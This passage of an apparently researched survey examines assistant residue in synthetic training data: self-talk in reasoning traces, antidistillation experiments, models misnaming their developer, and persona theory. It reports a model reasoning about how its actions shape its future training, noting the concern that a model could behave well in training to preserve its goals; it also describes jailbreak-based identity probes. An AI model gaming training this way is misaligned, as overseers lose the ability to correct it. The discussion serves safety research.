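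Rewriting can repair the sentence in the spring exercise by keeping the number and dropping the remark about being an AI. However, it sends the text through a chat model again, which may add its own preamble. If a developer had 150,000 flagged documents rewritten and 1% came back with a new preamble, the developer would have 1,500 new cases to find. Rewriting also replaces wording throughout the document, even in sentences that had no problems, which gives the rewriting model more chances to leave stylistic or hidden residue.

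Developers can use different remedies for different parts of a dataset. *DataOrchestra* (2026) describes a system that decides for each chunk of text whether to drop it, clean it or leave it unchanged. Developers could take the same approach to assistant residue, dropping bare refusals, trimming greetings and sign-offs, and rewriting only the sentences where the residue can't otherwise be separated from the physics.

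## Self-talk in distilled reasoning traces

A reasoning trace presents a problem as it is being worked out, including false starts, while a textbook presents the finished result. Traces are usually in the first person. Because a chat model writes the trace while preparing a reply, it often mentions the user, the wording of the task, the format instructions and its own doubts. Such sentences are stray leftovers in a textbook chapter, but they can be a large part of a trace, and a student model may need some of them.

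*Style over Substance* (Lippmann and Yang, 2025) gives the example of a puzzle about how many blue golf balls a juggler has if half of the juggler's 16 balls are golf balls and half of the golf balls are blue. A textbook would solve this in one line, but the model's trace opens with "Okay, let's see", restates the puzzle and halves 16 twice to get 4. It then returns to the question, repeats both halvings and adds a suggestion to visualise the balls.

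Lippmann and Yang examined about 17,000 successful traces from a leading reasoning model and found four recurring stages: framing the problem, exploring approaches, verifying results and synthesizing them. Set phrases, which they call pivots, mark the moves between stages. "Wait" signals an error, "Let me check" a test, "What if" another approach, and "Now I see how" a synthesis. At least three of these four types appeared in 96.1% of the traces. A phrase list that included the pivots would therefore flag almost every trace and be useless for deciding what to delete.

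### An annotated trace

The trace below is a constructed example. A laboratory orders 7 boxes of 24 test tubes, 15 tubes arrive broken, and the question is how many are usable.

| Line of the trace | Mark |
|---|---|
| Okay, so the user wants the number of usable tubes. | Self-talk, then a remark about the user |
| The instructions say to answer with a single number. | Remark about the task |
| There are 7 boxes of 24, and 7 × 24 = 148. | Calculation, with an error |
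| Hmm, wait. | Self-talk |
| 7 × 20 = 140 and 7 × 4 = 28, which makes 168, so 148 was wrong. | Checking |
| I'm a language model, and I often slip on multiplication. | Remark about being a model |
| 168 − 15 = 153. | Calculation |
| Adding back the 15 gives 168, and 168 ÷ 7 = 24, as it should be. | Checking |
| The user probably doesn't need the steps, so I'll just give 153. | Remark about the user, joined to the answer |

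The remarks about the user, the instructions, and being a model are explicit residue. The remark about being a model also teaches the student a claim about its own abilities that may be false. "Okay, so" is stylistic residue and can be deleted without loss. The checks are ordinary mathematics, not residue.

"Hmm, wait" is harder to classify because it sounds like a person muttering but also marks the previous line as wrong. Here the next line also states that 148 was wrong, but if "wait" were the only sign of the correction, deleting it would leave two contradictory products. A developer could delete the wrong line as well, but the solution would then no longer show a mistake being caught.

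### The reformulation study

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, removed self-talk to make traces worse for training. They wanted companies to be able to show users a model's reasoning without letting competitors distil it. A developer cleaning traces would do something very similar, so the method's success suggests that cleaning may also make traces worse for training.

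The argument starts from how much each token changes the student during training. Suppose the student gives probability p to the token that the teacher wrote. The gradient is the direction and size of the correction that training makes. With respect to the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities, its squared length is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, plus 1, minus 2p. If the remaining probability is spread thinly over many tokens, this is about 0.81 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.01 when p is 0.9, and about 0.01 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.81 when p is 0.1. Taking square roots gives lengths of about 0.1 and 0.9, so the correction for the unexpected token is about nine times as long.

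Ding and colleagues examined the probabilities a student model assigned to the tokens in a teacher's reasoning traces. Many of the low-probability tokens were self-talk, such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let's". "Hmm" and "Wait" stayed less probable than the average token throughout training. They concluded that words with almost no reasoning content disproportionately influence the student.

That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. A large gradient shows that a token changes the student, but the change may consist mostly of learning to write "Hmm". The token's probability would also stay low if the teacher could just as well have written "Okay" or "So". Even on this reading, the finding is a concern for persona residue, because it implies that students get strong training in the teacher's voice. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) similarly reports that, on competition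 maths problems, a student distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 used "anthropomorphic tokens" and logical connectors much as R1 did.

Ding and colleagues first prompted GPT-4o to turn self-talk in the traces into plain statements, avoid "I", "me", "we" and "let's", and leave everything else alone. This also bans the "we" of mathematical writing, which isn't residue. They then prompted it to move a few important intermediate conclusions ahead of the reasoning that led to them. Textbooks use this order when they state a lemma before proving it, but a model that writes one token at a time would have to produce the conclusion before doing the work. Finally, they trained a small model on GPT-4o's rewrites to do the same job cheaply.

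The rewritten traces stayed close to the originals. Self-talk keywords fell from 2.9% to 0.4% of the text, and most of the 31 people surveyed judged the rewritten version about as informative. But some edits also changed the meaning. In one trace about the angle between clock hands, "let me verify this again to be sure" became "Verification is necessary to ensure accuracy". This edit replaced a statement that the model was about to check its work with a general recommendation to check.

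The students did clearly worse on the rewritten traces. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and science.

| Student | Traces in training set | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17,000 | 32.40 | 25.89 | −6.51 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,000 | 49.93 | 42.26 | −7.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17,000 | 46.01 | 35.83 | −10.19 |
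| Qwen2.5-14B | 17,000 | 60.80 | 49.76 | −11.05 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 69.76 | 63.65 | −6.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 114,000 | 56.06 | 43.60 | −12.46 |

The 32-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, fell from 54.17 to 46.88. More data did not make up the difference for the 7-billion-parameter maths model, which scored lower after training on 114,000 rewritten traces than after training on 17,000 original ones.

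However, every student in the study trained either on the original traces or on traces with the self-talk removed and the order changed. Ding and colleagues therefore can't determine from these results whether students learn less from traces without self-talk, because the reordering could have caused most of the loss.

### Removing the words but keeping the order

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the missing experiment. The researchers took 4,618 correct maths traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in various ways, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. For one version, they used GPT-4o-mini to find sentences containing keywords such as "wait", "let me think again" and "but", then removed those sentences. For others, they changed the digits or rearranged the reasoning steps. They averaged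 the scores over four maths benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 56.7 |
| Unaltered | 66.3 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5 |
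| Irrelevant steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Removing every keyword lowered the student's score by 3.3 points, about a third of what it had gained from training. The real effect could be smaller. Removing half of the keywords lowered the score by only 0.4 points, while removing a fifth lowered it by 4.0, which makes sense only if chance moves these scores by several points. About half of the 3.3-point gap comes from AIME 2024, where the student trained without keywords solved 10 problems instead of 12. In *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, the conference version of the same work, the researchers say they did the training in a single run, so there is no repeat to compare it with.

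Shuffling all the steps wiped out the gain. This makes reordering the likelier cause of the losses that Ding and colleagues saw, but doesn't prove it. Ding's group moved only a few sentences in each segment, and when Li and colleagues shuffled just a third of the steps, the average fell by 4.0 points, no more than it did after removing a fifth of the keywords. Keyword removal is also milder than rewriting all self-talk, because it would leave "the user wants" in place.

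A more recent experiment, *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026), comes closer to a full cleaning. Ngo and Chattopadhyay also wanted to stop competitors from copying a model. They altered the teacher's internal activity so that it wrote in one of four awkward styles: thinking aloud, digressing into an irrelevant problem, following a wrong path before correcting itself, or using dense jargon. Student models trained on a mixture of these traces lost roughly 6–12% on two maths benchmarks.

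Ngo and Chattopadhyay then took the role of a competitor and had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rewrite the awkward traces in a plain, direct tone, dropping asides but keeping every fact, every calculation and the order of the steps. This largely undid the defence. The rewritten wandering, wrong-path and jargon traces became the easier ones to learn from, which the researchers attributed to the detail these long traces still contained. An older paraphrasing program, which swaps words and moves sentences around, did not help.

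In this experiment, a plain voice was compatible with good training data. The teacher was Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary chat model without R1's habit of long deliberation, and the students had at most 8 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter student learning from R1 might not do as well. The rewriting prompt also specifies text "as if written by a single careful tutor", which replaces one character with another.

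Together, these experiments suggest that removing self-talk lowers a student's score by a few points at most, as long as the mistakes, the corrections and the order of the steps are kept. Someone could test this directly by applying only Ding and colleagues' first prompt to the traces they used, then training several students on each version.

### Form and content

Most of this research is more broadly about whether students learn to reason from a trace's content or from its layout. Lippmann and Yang tested this by imitating the layout. One of their two datasets contained traces from DeepSeek R1. For the other, they prompted GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, with a description of the four stages and a list of the pivots to use. Each dataset had about 18,000 traces with correct answers.

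The imitations worked nearly as well as R1's traces. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Llama 3.2 3B went from 36.4% to 68.4% after training on R1's traces and to 64.2% after training on the imitations. Qwen2.5-32B went from 16.7% to 46.7% on AIME 2024 after training on GPT-4o's imitations, although GPT-4o scored 16.7% with the same prompt. Qwen can't simply have copied GPT-4o's ability. Training on the traces probably gave it a way of working that made better use of its existing capabilities.

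Lippmann and Yang also altered the imitations to end in wrong answers. After training on them, Llama still reached 48.2% on MATH500, compared with 40.6% after training on correct answers without traces. Lippmann and Yang do not conclude that style alone is enough, because the altered traces contained correct reasoning up to the answer.

By "style" they mean the length of a trace and how often it backtracks, as well as its wording. Li and colleagues would call most of that structure. The title suggests that students learn from the voice, but this broad definition makes it a weak reason to leave self-talk alone. The two studies agree that students benefit from seeing a solver try something, test it and go back, but only Li and colleagues tried removing the words and keeping the rest.

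Their experiments also show the reverse case, in which the student learns the self-talk but not the skill. When they deleted 67% of the steps, the student used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as before training, but its average score fell from 56.7 to 53.5. The student trained without keywords kept most of the skill, so either can occur without the other. This is encouraging for a domain-restricted model, which needs only the skill.

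Replacing traces with polished solutions is a worse option. With all the reasoning steps deleted, the student still saw a correct, step-by-step written solution, but its score fell 7 points from where it started. In this experiment, textbook solutions did not teach a chat model to reason through hard problems, though they may be fine for teaching a base model physics.

An experiment in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) seems to contradict the importance of structure. Researchers trained models from scratch on traces from a formal solver, then on corrupted traces whose steps had nothing to do with the problem. The corrupted traces worked about as well, and better on unfamiliar kinds of task. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that irrelevant steps were the most harmful structural change. The results may differ because a model trained from scratch on solver output has no earlier habits of reasoning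 in English that irrelevant steps could disrupt. Solver traces also contain no self-talk, so intermediate steps can evidently help a model without it, as verified formal solutions do.

The text's familiarity to the student is a further complication. *Shape of Thought* (2025) argues that synthetic traces with wrong answers can teach better than correct human solutions because they are closer to what the student would write. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that polished answers from a stronger model often got higher quality ratings than small models' own answers but taught those models less. This could explain part of the loss that Ding and colleagues measured, since their students were trained on another model's rewrites.

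It also conflicts with their explanation. If the student learns best from familiar text, deleting words to which it assigns low probability should help, but if those words drive learning, deleting them should hurt. No one has tested either account on self-talk alone.

### Checks and doubts

Much of the self-talk in a trace accompanies checking, and much of this checking achieves little. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that what models write after reaching an answer is mostly shallow self-monitoring that rarely leads to a real revision. In *Backtracking is Decorative*, removing the internal signal that makes a model break off with "Wait" or "Actually" cut backtracking by about half, and the model still got just as many answers right.

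Checks can be useful in training data even if they rarely change the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) also found that most reflections leave the answer unchanged. But when the researchers cut traces off after the first, second or later candidate answer and trained students on each version, the students that had seen more reflection were more accurate. Their first answers, which come before any checking, improved. A trained model may be able to skip checks that were useful as training examples.

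Expressions of doubt also give some information about whether a step is correct. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) sorted reasoning models' comments on their own steps by tone. Steps that got a positive comment were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for an uncertain comment and 45.6% for a negative one. If a cleaning program turns "I'm not sure about this" into a flat statement, the student sees a step that is more likely than usual to be wrong but is stated with full confidence. A rewrite can express the doubt without the first person, as in "this step still needs checking".

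### What Olmo 3 filters and what it leaves out

The filters that developers use on traces have little to do with voice. The developers of *Olmo 3* removed traces with mass repetition, a sign that the teacher got stuck in a loop, and traces with 5% or more Chinese characters, a sign that it switched languages. "Hmm, wait" and "the user wants" would pass both filters, as well as Olmo 3's filters for cutoff dates and model identity. "I'm a language model" probably would too, since it names no specific model.

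One member of the family, Olmo 3 Instruct, trains on answers without traces because its developers wanted short, quick replies for everyday chat and for calling other software, where they considered traces unnecessary. Its earlier training still included traces. All the Olmo 3 models start from the same base model, and the developers deliberately put reasoning traces and instruction data into a 100-billion-token stage of that model's training to prepare it for later work. A developer who picks a base model to avoid the assistant persona would need to check whether its training included such data.

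### Reasoning about training

Traces can also contain self-reference that is much further from arithmetic. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, described an example in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reading transcripts from standard behavioural tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect later models, although nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models. It considered that developers might train on its outputs, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely. Sometimes it also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be.

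GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. Højmark and Newman were concerned because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. Developers also use this kind of training for strong mathematical reasoners, so the habit could appear in technical traces, though nobody has reported how often it does.

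One such passage would do more harm to a domain-restricted model than many pleasantries, because the student learns to continue first-person text in which an AI system has preferences about its own future. A grader that checks only the final answer would miss it, and a phrase list for "As an AI" might too. Developers would have to search separately for mentions of training, rewards and future versions of the model, then read the results, because "training" and "reward" are also ordinary words in machine learning exercises.

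## What models trained on such text say about themselves

One way to find out what a student has learned from synthetic text is to see how it describes itself.

### phi-1.5 and the self-aware AI

An early example is phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Microsoft Research. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) describes its training set of 30 billion tokens. About 20 billion were new textbook-style text that existing language models generated from 20,000 topics, and only 6 billion, all filtered code, were not synthetic. The researchers did no post-training, so phi-1.5 is a base model that learned most of what it knew about people and AI from text written by other models.

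The researchers gave phi-1.5 the start of a sentence in which the speaker imagines being an AI that has just become self-aware, after years of following human directives, and is about to say what it would do first. They gave the same words to two larger base models trained on web text. Falcon-7B's narrator would "try to kill all of them", and Llama2-7B's would try to work out what it was. Both models then got stuck repeating their last sentence. phi-1.5's narrator would try to understand the motives behind the directives, and the text soon turned into a lesson on theory of mind, the ability to understand that others have their own thoughts and feelings. The lesson included a definition, an example about a directive that turned out to cause harm, and a closing paragraph containing "In conclusion".

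The researchers see this as a sign that textbook data makes a model less likely to fall back on science fiction. It is decent evidence about where phi-1.5 got its material, since theory of mind was among the subjects chosen for the synthetic textbooks, but much weaker evidence about how the model conceives of itself. phi-1.5 writes "As an AI, I had no concept of theory of mind", but the prompt had already made the narrator an AI, and any competent continuation would keep it one. For the same reason, the Falcon-7B text doesn't show that Falcon-7B wants to kill anyone. A better test would leave the speaker unspecified and count, over many samples, how often the model made the speaker an AI. The researchers had also trained a model of the same size as phi-1.5 on filtered web text alone, which would have been a better comparison, but for comparison they print continuations only from the two larger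 models.

phi-1.5's ability to chat is more informative because nobody had planned it. In *It's All Training*, the assistant-like behaviour of models trained on synthetic text was deliberate, whereas phi-1.5 could follow simple instructions and hold a basic conversation without any training for it. Li, Bubeck and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the exercises and answers in the synthetic textbooks. One of their examples supports them. Given a request for a polite review of a video game, phi-1.5 wrote one, then carried on with a new exercise asking for a rude review and an answer to it. They did not train a version without exercises, so the explanation remains a guess.

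In the two printed conversations between Alice and Bob, phi-1.5 writes Bob's replies. Four of the six replies begin with "Sure", as an AI assistant's often do, but Bob never claims to be an AI.

### Asking models who they are

Most research on self-description looks for models that give another company's name, because their developers almost certainly didn't mean to teach them that. A model calling itself a helpful AI is less informative, since it could have learned this almost anywhere, including from its own developers.

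The simplest method is to ask the models directly, as Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. They put 77 questions such as "Who are you?" to 27 models, and also asked in languages that the developers might have neglected, such as Chinese for an American model. Seven of the 27 models (26%) showed some confusion about their identity. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

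These counts depend on how many questions the researchers ask. Li, Zhuang and colleagues counted a model as confused after its first mistake and stopped questioning it. If a model had a 1% chance of making a mistake on each question, its chance of making at least one in 77 questions would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁷, or about 54%. The researchers' definition of confusion is also broad, since it includes a vague description of the model's purpose as well as a wrong name, although wrong creators made up 63% of the cases.

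An answer that seems to misidentify the model can also be correct. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of a website where people compare anonymous models, lists several entries that answered "I am ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI". Those entries have "router" in their names, and a router usually passes each question to another model, so some of the answers may have come from ChatGPT.

Models that reason before answering may identify themselves more accurately. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that four reasoning models gave the wrong model family in only 4 of 320 trials, while the non-reasoning models in the study did not clearly recognize their own identity.

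### Indirect probes

Developers can train a model to answer direct questions about its identity correctly, so some researchers ask indirectly. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) uses 12 prompts that disguise the question. In one, the model has to complete a sentence about who developed it, for a museum exhibit about the model 50 years from now. In another, the user plays a detective in a low-budget film who is tracing the model's origins. If the model evades the question, a second model asks up to three increasingly direct follow-ups. A third model then judges the conversation. The strict rate is the share of conversations in which the model states a wrong identity directly, in the first person. The lenient rate also includes wrong identities that the model hedges or gives as part of a story.

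Strict rates for 16 recent models ranged from 0% to 82%. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest strict rate, and its lenient rate was 96%. GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B were close to zero. Most of the wrong claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

The rates also changed a lot between successive versions of the same model. The strict rate fell from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61% in Kimi-K2.5 to 11% in Kimi-K2.6. Krishna and Jain suggest that the newer versions had more training about their identity, but could not confirm it. If they are right, the test measures how thoroughly developers taught a model its name at least as much as what the model learned from other text. The prompts may also cause some of the errors, because asking for a detective story encourages a model to make things up. Krishna and Jain call their results correlational, and a manual check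 showed that the judge was sometimes inconsistent in separating direct claims from hedged ones.

### Two measures of distillation

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much a model had learned from other models' outputs. Their identity measure combines questions about a model's developer with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. Software keeps the prompts that produce a contradiction, varies them and tests the new versions.

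The study scores the answers in three ways. The loose score counts any answer that contradicts the known facts about the model, and the strict score counts only claims to be another known system. The hard score counts only answers that contain identity-related keywords when the prompt contains none, so the prompt can't have suggested the name. DeepSeek-V3 scored 34% on the loose measure, 25% on the strict one and 7% on the hard one. The prompts probably supplied many of the names, though the keyword rule may exclude some genuine cases. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3, did no better, so reasoning does not always correct a wrong identity.

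The other measure is response similarity. A judge model compares a model's answers with GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, and scores their similarity from 1 to 5. The researchers tested models on general questions, mathematics problems and prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations.

The similarity and identity measures disagree about Phi-4, a later model in the phi series that Lee, Zhou and colleagues describe as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT. Its average similarity score was 4.05, the same as that of GLM-4-Plus, which was among the models with the most suspicious answers about identity. On mathematics problems alone, Phi-4 scored 4.40, so its answers resembled those of the reference version of GPT-4o more closely than an earlier version's did (4.31). Yet Phi-4 mostly said that Microsoft had developed it, sometimes together with OpenAI. The researchers infer that its developers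 had curated the data about its identity.

The researchers also compared base models with the chat models developers made from them. The table gives strict scores, so lower numbers mean fewer claims to be another system.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
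| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee, Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a higher degree of distillation in base models. But a chat model has seen all the text that its base model saw, so it can't have learned less from other models. More likely, post-training taught the chat models what to answer. A developer who trains a domain-restricted model without post-training would miss that correction. On the other hand, a chat template already implies that an assistant will answer, much as the phi-1.5 prompt supplied an AI narrator. A base model that says it is GPT in a chat template may never mention GPT when it continues a chapter on optics.

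### Where the wrong name comes from

A model might call itself ChatGPT because its developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, because its training data included a lot of web text by or about ChatGPT, or because it made up a plausible answer. Researchers disagree about which cause is most common, and the available tests don't distinguish the three very well.

The best evidence for inherited teacher text concerns Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Lee, Zhou and colleagues found that when Qwen-Max misidentified itself, 32% of its answers referred to Claude, while the open Qwen2.5 models mostly referred to GPT. When given a jailbreak prompt, Qwen-Max typically refused to play a role and then introduced itself as Claude, in wording very similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. News articles about Claude could have taught it the name, but probably not the refusal or its wording. Conversations with Claude that people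 posted online could have taught it all three, even if nobody at Alibaba used Claude as a teacher.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues report that iFlytek, a Chinese company, gave the web-text explanation after output from its model Spark appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. iFlytek denied that Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT and blamed common training data that contained links to OpenAI. The company had an obvious reason to say this, since it was accused of copying, but another of their examples fits the explanation well. When prompted in Chinese, Google's Gemini-Pro produced output identifying it as Wenxin, a model from Baidu. It would be odd for Google to use Wenxin as a teacher on purpose, and Chinese web pages probably contained plenty of text by or about Wenxin.

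Li, Zhuang and colleagues concluded that confused models, whose answers identified them as a different model, were hallucinating, or producing made-up answers. They gave several models the same questions, counted how often each used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and measured the distance between the results. Versions of the same model were close together, with a distance of only 0.9 between two sizes of GPT-2. Confused models were generally much further from the models named in their answers. The researchers reasoned that confused models were therefore not copies of those models, and that hallucination was the more likely cause.

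This is good evidence against the suspicion that a company has simply relabeled ChatGPT, but it is little evidence about training data. A model trained on 50,000 ChatGPT answers among billions of other documents would have its own mix of nouns and verbs, and might still identify itself as ChatGPT. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to examine or control the training data. They also note that models that haven't learned their own identity may rely on mentions of other models in their pretraining data, which is close to the web-text explanation.

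Models do invent facts of this kind. When Lee, Zhou and colleagues asked Llama, Gemini and GPT who had developed "PersonGPT", a name that kept appearing in jailbreak answers, all three made something up. But invention doesn't rule out the other explanations, because a model that guesses will tend to guess names that are common in its training text. Its guesses would cluster on OpenAI whether that text came from a teacher model or from the web.

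A controlled experiment could separate the effect of teacher text from that of web text. Researchers would train each copy of one base model on a different teacher's answers to the same questions, then ask each copy who it is. If the copies gave their teachers' names, they would have learned those names from the answers. Training a second set of copies on the same answers, with every name and self-description removed, would show how much the effect depends on those explicit statements. None of these studies of mistaken identity ran such an experiment.

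### Removing identity statements from CRAFTSG

In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed self-descriptions from training data, but they measured the models' safety, not how the models described themselves. They used CRAFTSG, which contains 26,346 questions and answers about Singapore that GPT-4 wrote without web access. GPT-4 often answered questions about recent events by saying that, as a language model, it did not have current information. About 15% of the answers contained a statement of this kind. By comparison, string rules removed only 1–2% of CORGI's educational questions and answers, so the choice of questions probably has a large effect on how much explicit residue a dataset contains.

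The students were Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, all already chat models. The researchers had another chat model rewrite the answers as plain paragraphs, where identity statements were easier to find. They then trained each student on the rewritten answers, once with the identity statements and once without. For training they used LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

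Afterwards, they gave each student 5,000 plainly harmful questions and 5,000 that included a jailbreak. The table shows the percentage of answers that another model judged unsafe.

| Student | Questions | Before training | Trained with identity statements | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Plain | 4.44 | 3.06 | 39.32 |
| Llama-3 | Jailbreak | 36.70 | 33.54 | 90.44 |
| Mistral | Plain | 16.00 | 24.00 | 37.98 |
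| Mistral | Jailbreak | 93.80 | 91.64 | 94.00 |
| Qwen2 | Plain | 4.12 | 4.34 | 5.78 |
| Qwen2 | Jailbreak | 86.50 | 75.00 | 83.18 |

On plain questions, removing the identity statements made Llama-3 about 13 times as likely to give an unsafe answer. The effect was smaller on Mistral and slight on Qwen2. Llama-3 also became more sensitive to role-play. Instructions to be a tourist guide in Singapore raised its rate of unsafe answers from 39.32% to 64.22% without the identity statements, but only from 3.06% to 4.50% with them.

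Li, Chen and colleagues believe that identity statements such as "As an AI" remind a student model that it is a language model, which helps preserve its safety training. They call this identity calibration. However, they probably removed refusals along with the identity statements. Their search patterns included "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "I am unable" as well as "As an AI", and they edited the matching answers by hand. They report that GPT-4 usually followed phrases like "as a language model" with a refusal such as "I can't", and then gave a more general answer. In most of those sentences, it would have been hard to delete the identity statement and keep the refusal. They also describe adding refusals to training data as a typical form of identity calibration.

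Refusals alone could explain the result, without any role for identity. Llama-3 had already learned to decline certain requests, and the unedited answers gave it thousands more examples of declining. In the edited data, every question got an answer, including those that GPT-4 had responded it could not answer properly. Training on this data could make a model refuse less often even if it had never learned to identify itself as an AI. To separate the effects of refusals and identity, researchers would need one version of the data that keeps "I can't give you current information" but drops "as a language model", and another that keeps the second phrase but drops the first.

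The researchers' explanation is based on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the training text. They argue that text similar to what a chat model has seen before gives a lower loss and does less damage to its safety training. The Llama-3 results do not fit this well. Rewriting the answers as plain paragraphs raised the training loss from 0.97 to 1.15, yet the unsafe rate on plain questions fell from 4.10% to 3.06%. Removing the identity statements then raised the loss only from 1.15 to 1.17, but the unsafe rate rose by 36 percentage points.

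Technical data may have a different effect. The researchers also trained the same students on Python exercises and on OpenPlatypus, a collection of science, code and mathematics problems. These sets probably contained few identity statements, because such problems rarely give an author reason to mention being an AI. After this training, Llama-3's unsafe rates on plain questions were 4.32% and 3.74%, about the same as before, while Mistral's rose from 16.00% to 29.76% and 46.70%. A lack of identity statements is therefore not enough to make Llama-3 unsafe on plain questions, and Mistral can become less safe for other reasons.

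The experiment matters to a developer cleaning technical data mainly if the student is already a chat model, because deleting every sentence that matches "As an AI" or "I cannot" could weaken refusals the developer wants to keep. A base model trained from scratch on technical text has no refusal training to lose. The researchers never asked the students who they were, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing identity statements changes how a student describes itself.

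### An identity feature inside a model

Researchers can also look for a model's self-conception in its internal activity instead of its answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A crosscoder is a small network that learns to describe the internal activity of two models with one list of features, each corresponding to a direction in that activity. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the list for features that only one model could use, which made differences between the models easier to find.

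One of the features reserved for GPT-OSS-20B related to ChatGPT, though an automatic labelling system had described it only as a general "OpenAI" feature. When the researchers steered the model by artificially strengthening this feature while it generated text, the model wrote that it was ChatGPT and that OpenAI had trained it.

A student model could have a feature like this even if its technical writing never mentions ChatGPT, and a developer who read only that writing would miss it.

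Steering shows what a feature can cause when researchers strengthen it artificially, not how much it affects the model in normal use. Jiralerspong and Bricken also make no claim about where their features come from. OpenAI may have trained GPT-OSS-20B to give this identity, or the model may have learned it from text that ChatGPT wrote. The DeepSeek model had no matching feature, but the researchers say only that it does not represent the idea in a directly corresponding way. It may still contain information about what ChatGPT is.

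To use this method on persona residue, a developer would compare a student before and after training on synthetic text and look for a new identity feature. However, Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can perform poorly when comparing a base model with a further-trained version of it. Comparing two separately trained students, one on human text and one on synthetic text, might work better but would require training both.

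## How first-person text becomes a character

A sentence such as "As an AI, I can't time a real spring" could affect a student model in two ways. The model might learn only that solutions sometimes contain such sentences, just as it learns that textbook chapters end with exercises. Or it might start to write as the kind of character who would say this, with that character's other habits and values, even in conversations unrelated to springs. The second outcome would be much worse for a domain-restricted model.

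### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, a theory Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, describes how the second outcome could happen. Pretraining gives a network a distribution over characters, including various guesses about what an AI assistant is like. Each post-training example then serves as evidence, so characters who would have given that reply become more probable and others become less probable. The result is still a distribution, and a conversation's context can change which version of the assistant appears. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting a chat model's behavior by asking what the assistant character would do.

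A model infers who wrote a text roughly by Bayes' rule. Suppose that, partway through a physics solution, a model assigns odds of 1 to 99 that the author is an AI assistant rather than a human textbook writer. The next line is an offer to show the overdamped case too, which an assistant is 200 times as likely as a textbook writer to write. The odds become 200 to 99, a probability of about 67%. An equation of motion wouldn't change the odds, because both authors are equally likely to write it. If the model had not learned the concept of an AI assistant, the odds would start at zero and no evidence could raise them.

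Marks and colleagues acknowledge that post-training can teach new capabilities, and they think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates on evidence.

The theory explains some odd results. A model trained to use archaic bird names may claim that the United States has 38 states, presumably because someone who uses those names probably lives in the 19th century. Another model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of this. This result is closer to explicit residue, because plain statements about a character changed how the model played it.

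Post-training may also do more than select a character, since the assistant's preferences can affect text that the assistant is not supposed to be speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. The model completed the message with the outcome for the preferred task 88% of the time and the outcome for the harmful task 1% of the time, while its base model typically gave both about equal probability. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports a similar bias in most of the post-trained models tested.

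*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern inside Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model. When the model played an assigned role, it kept a core of internal features associated with the assistant. That core was absent when it wrote characters in stories. This is further reason to doubt that a prompt asking for a "seasoned scholar" replaces the assistant persona.

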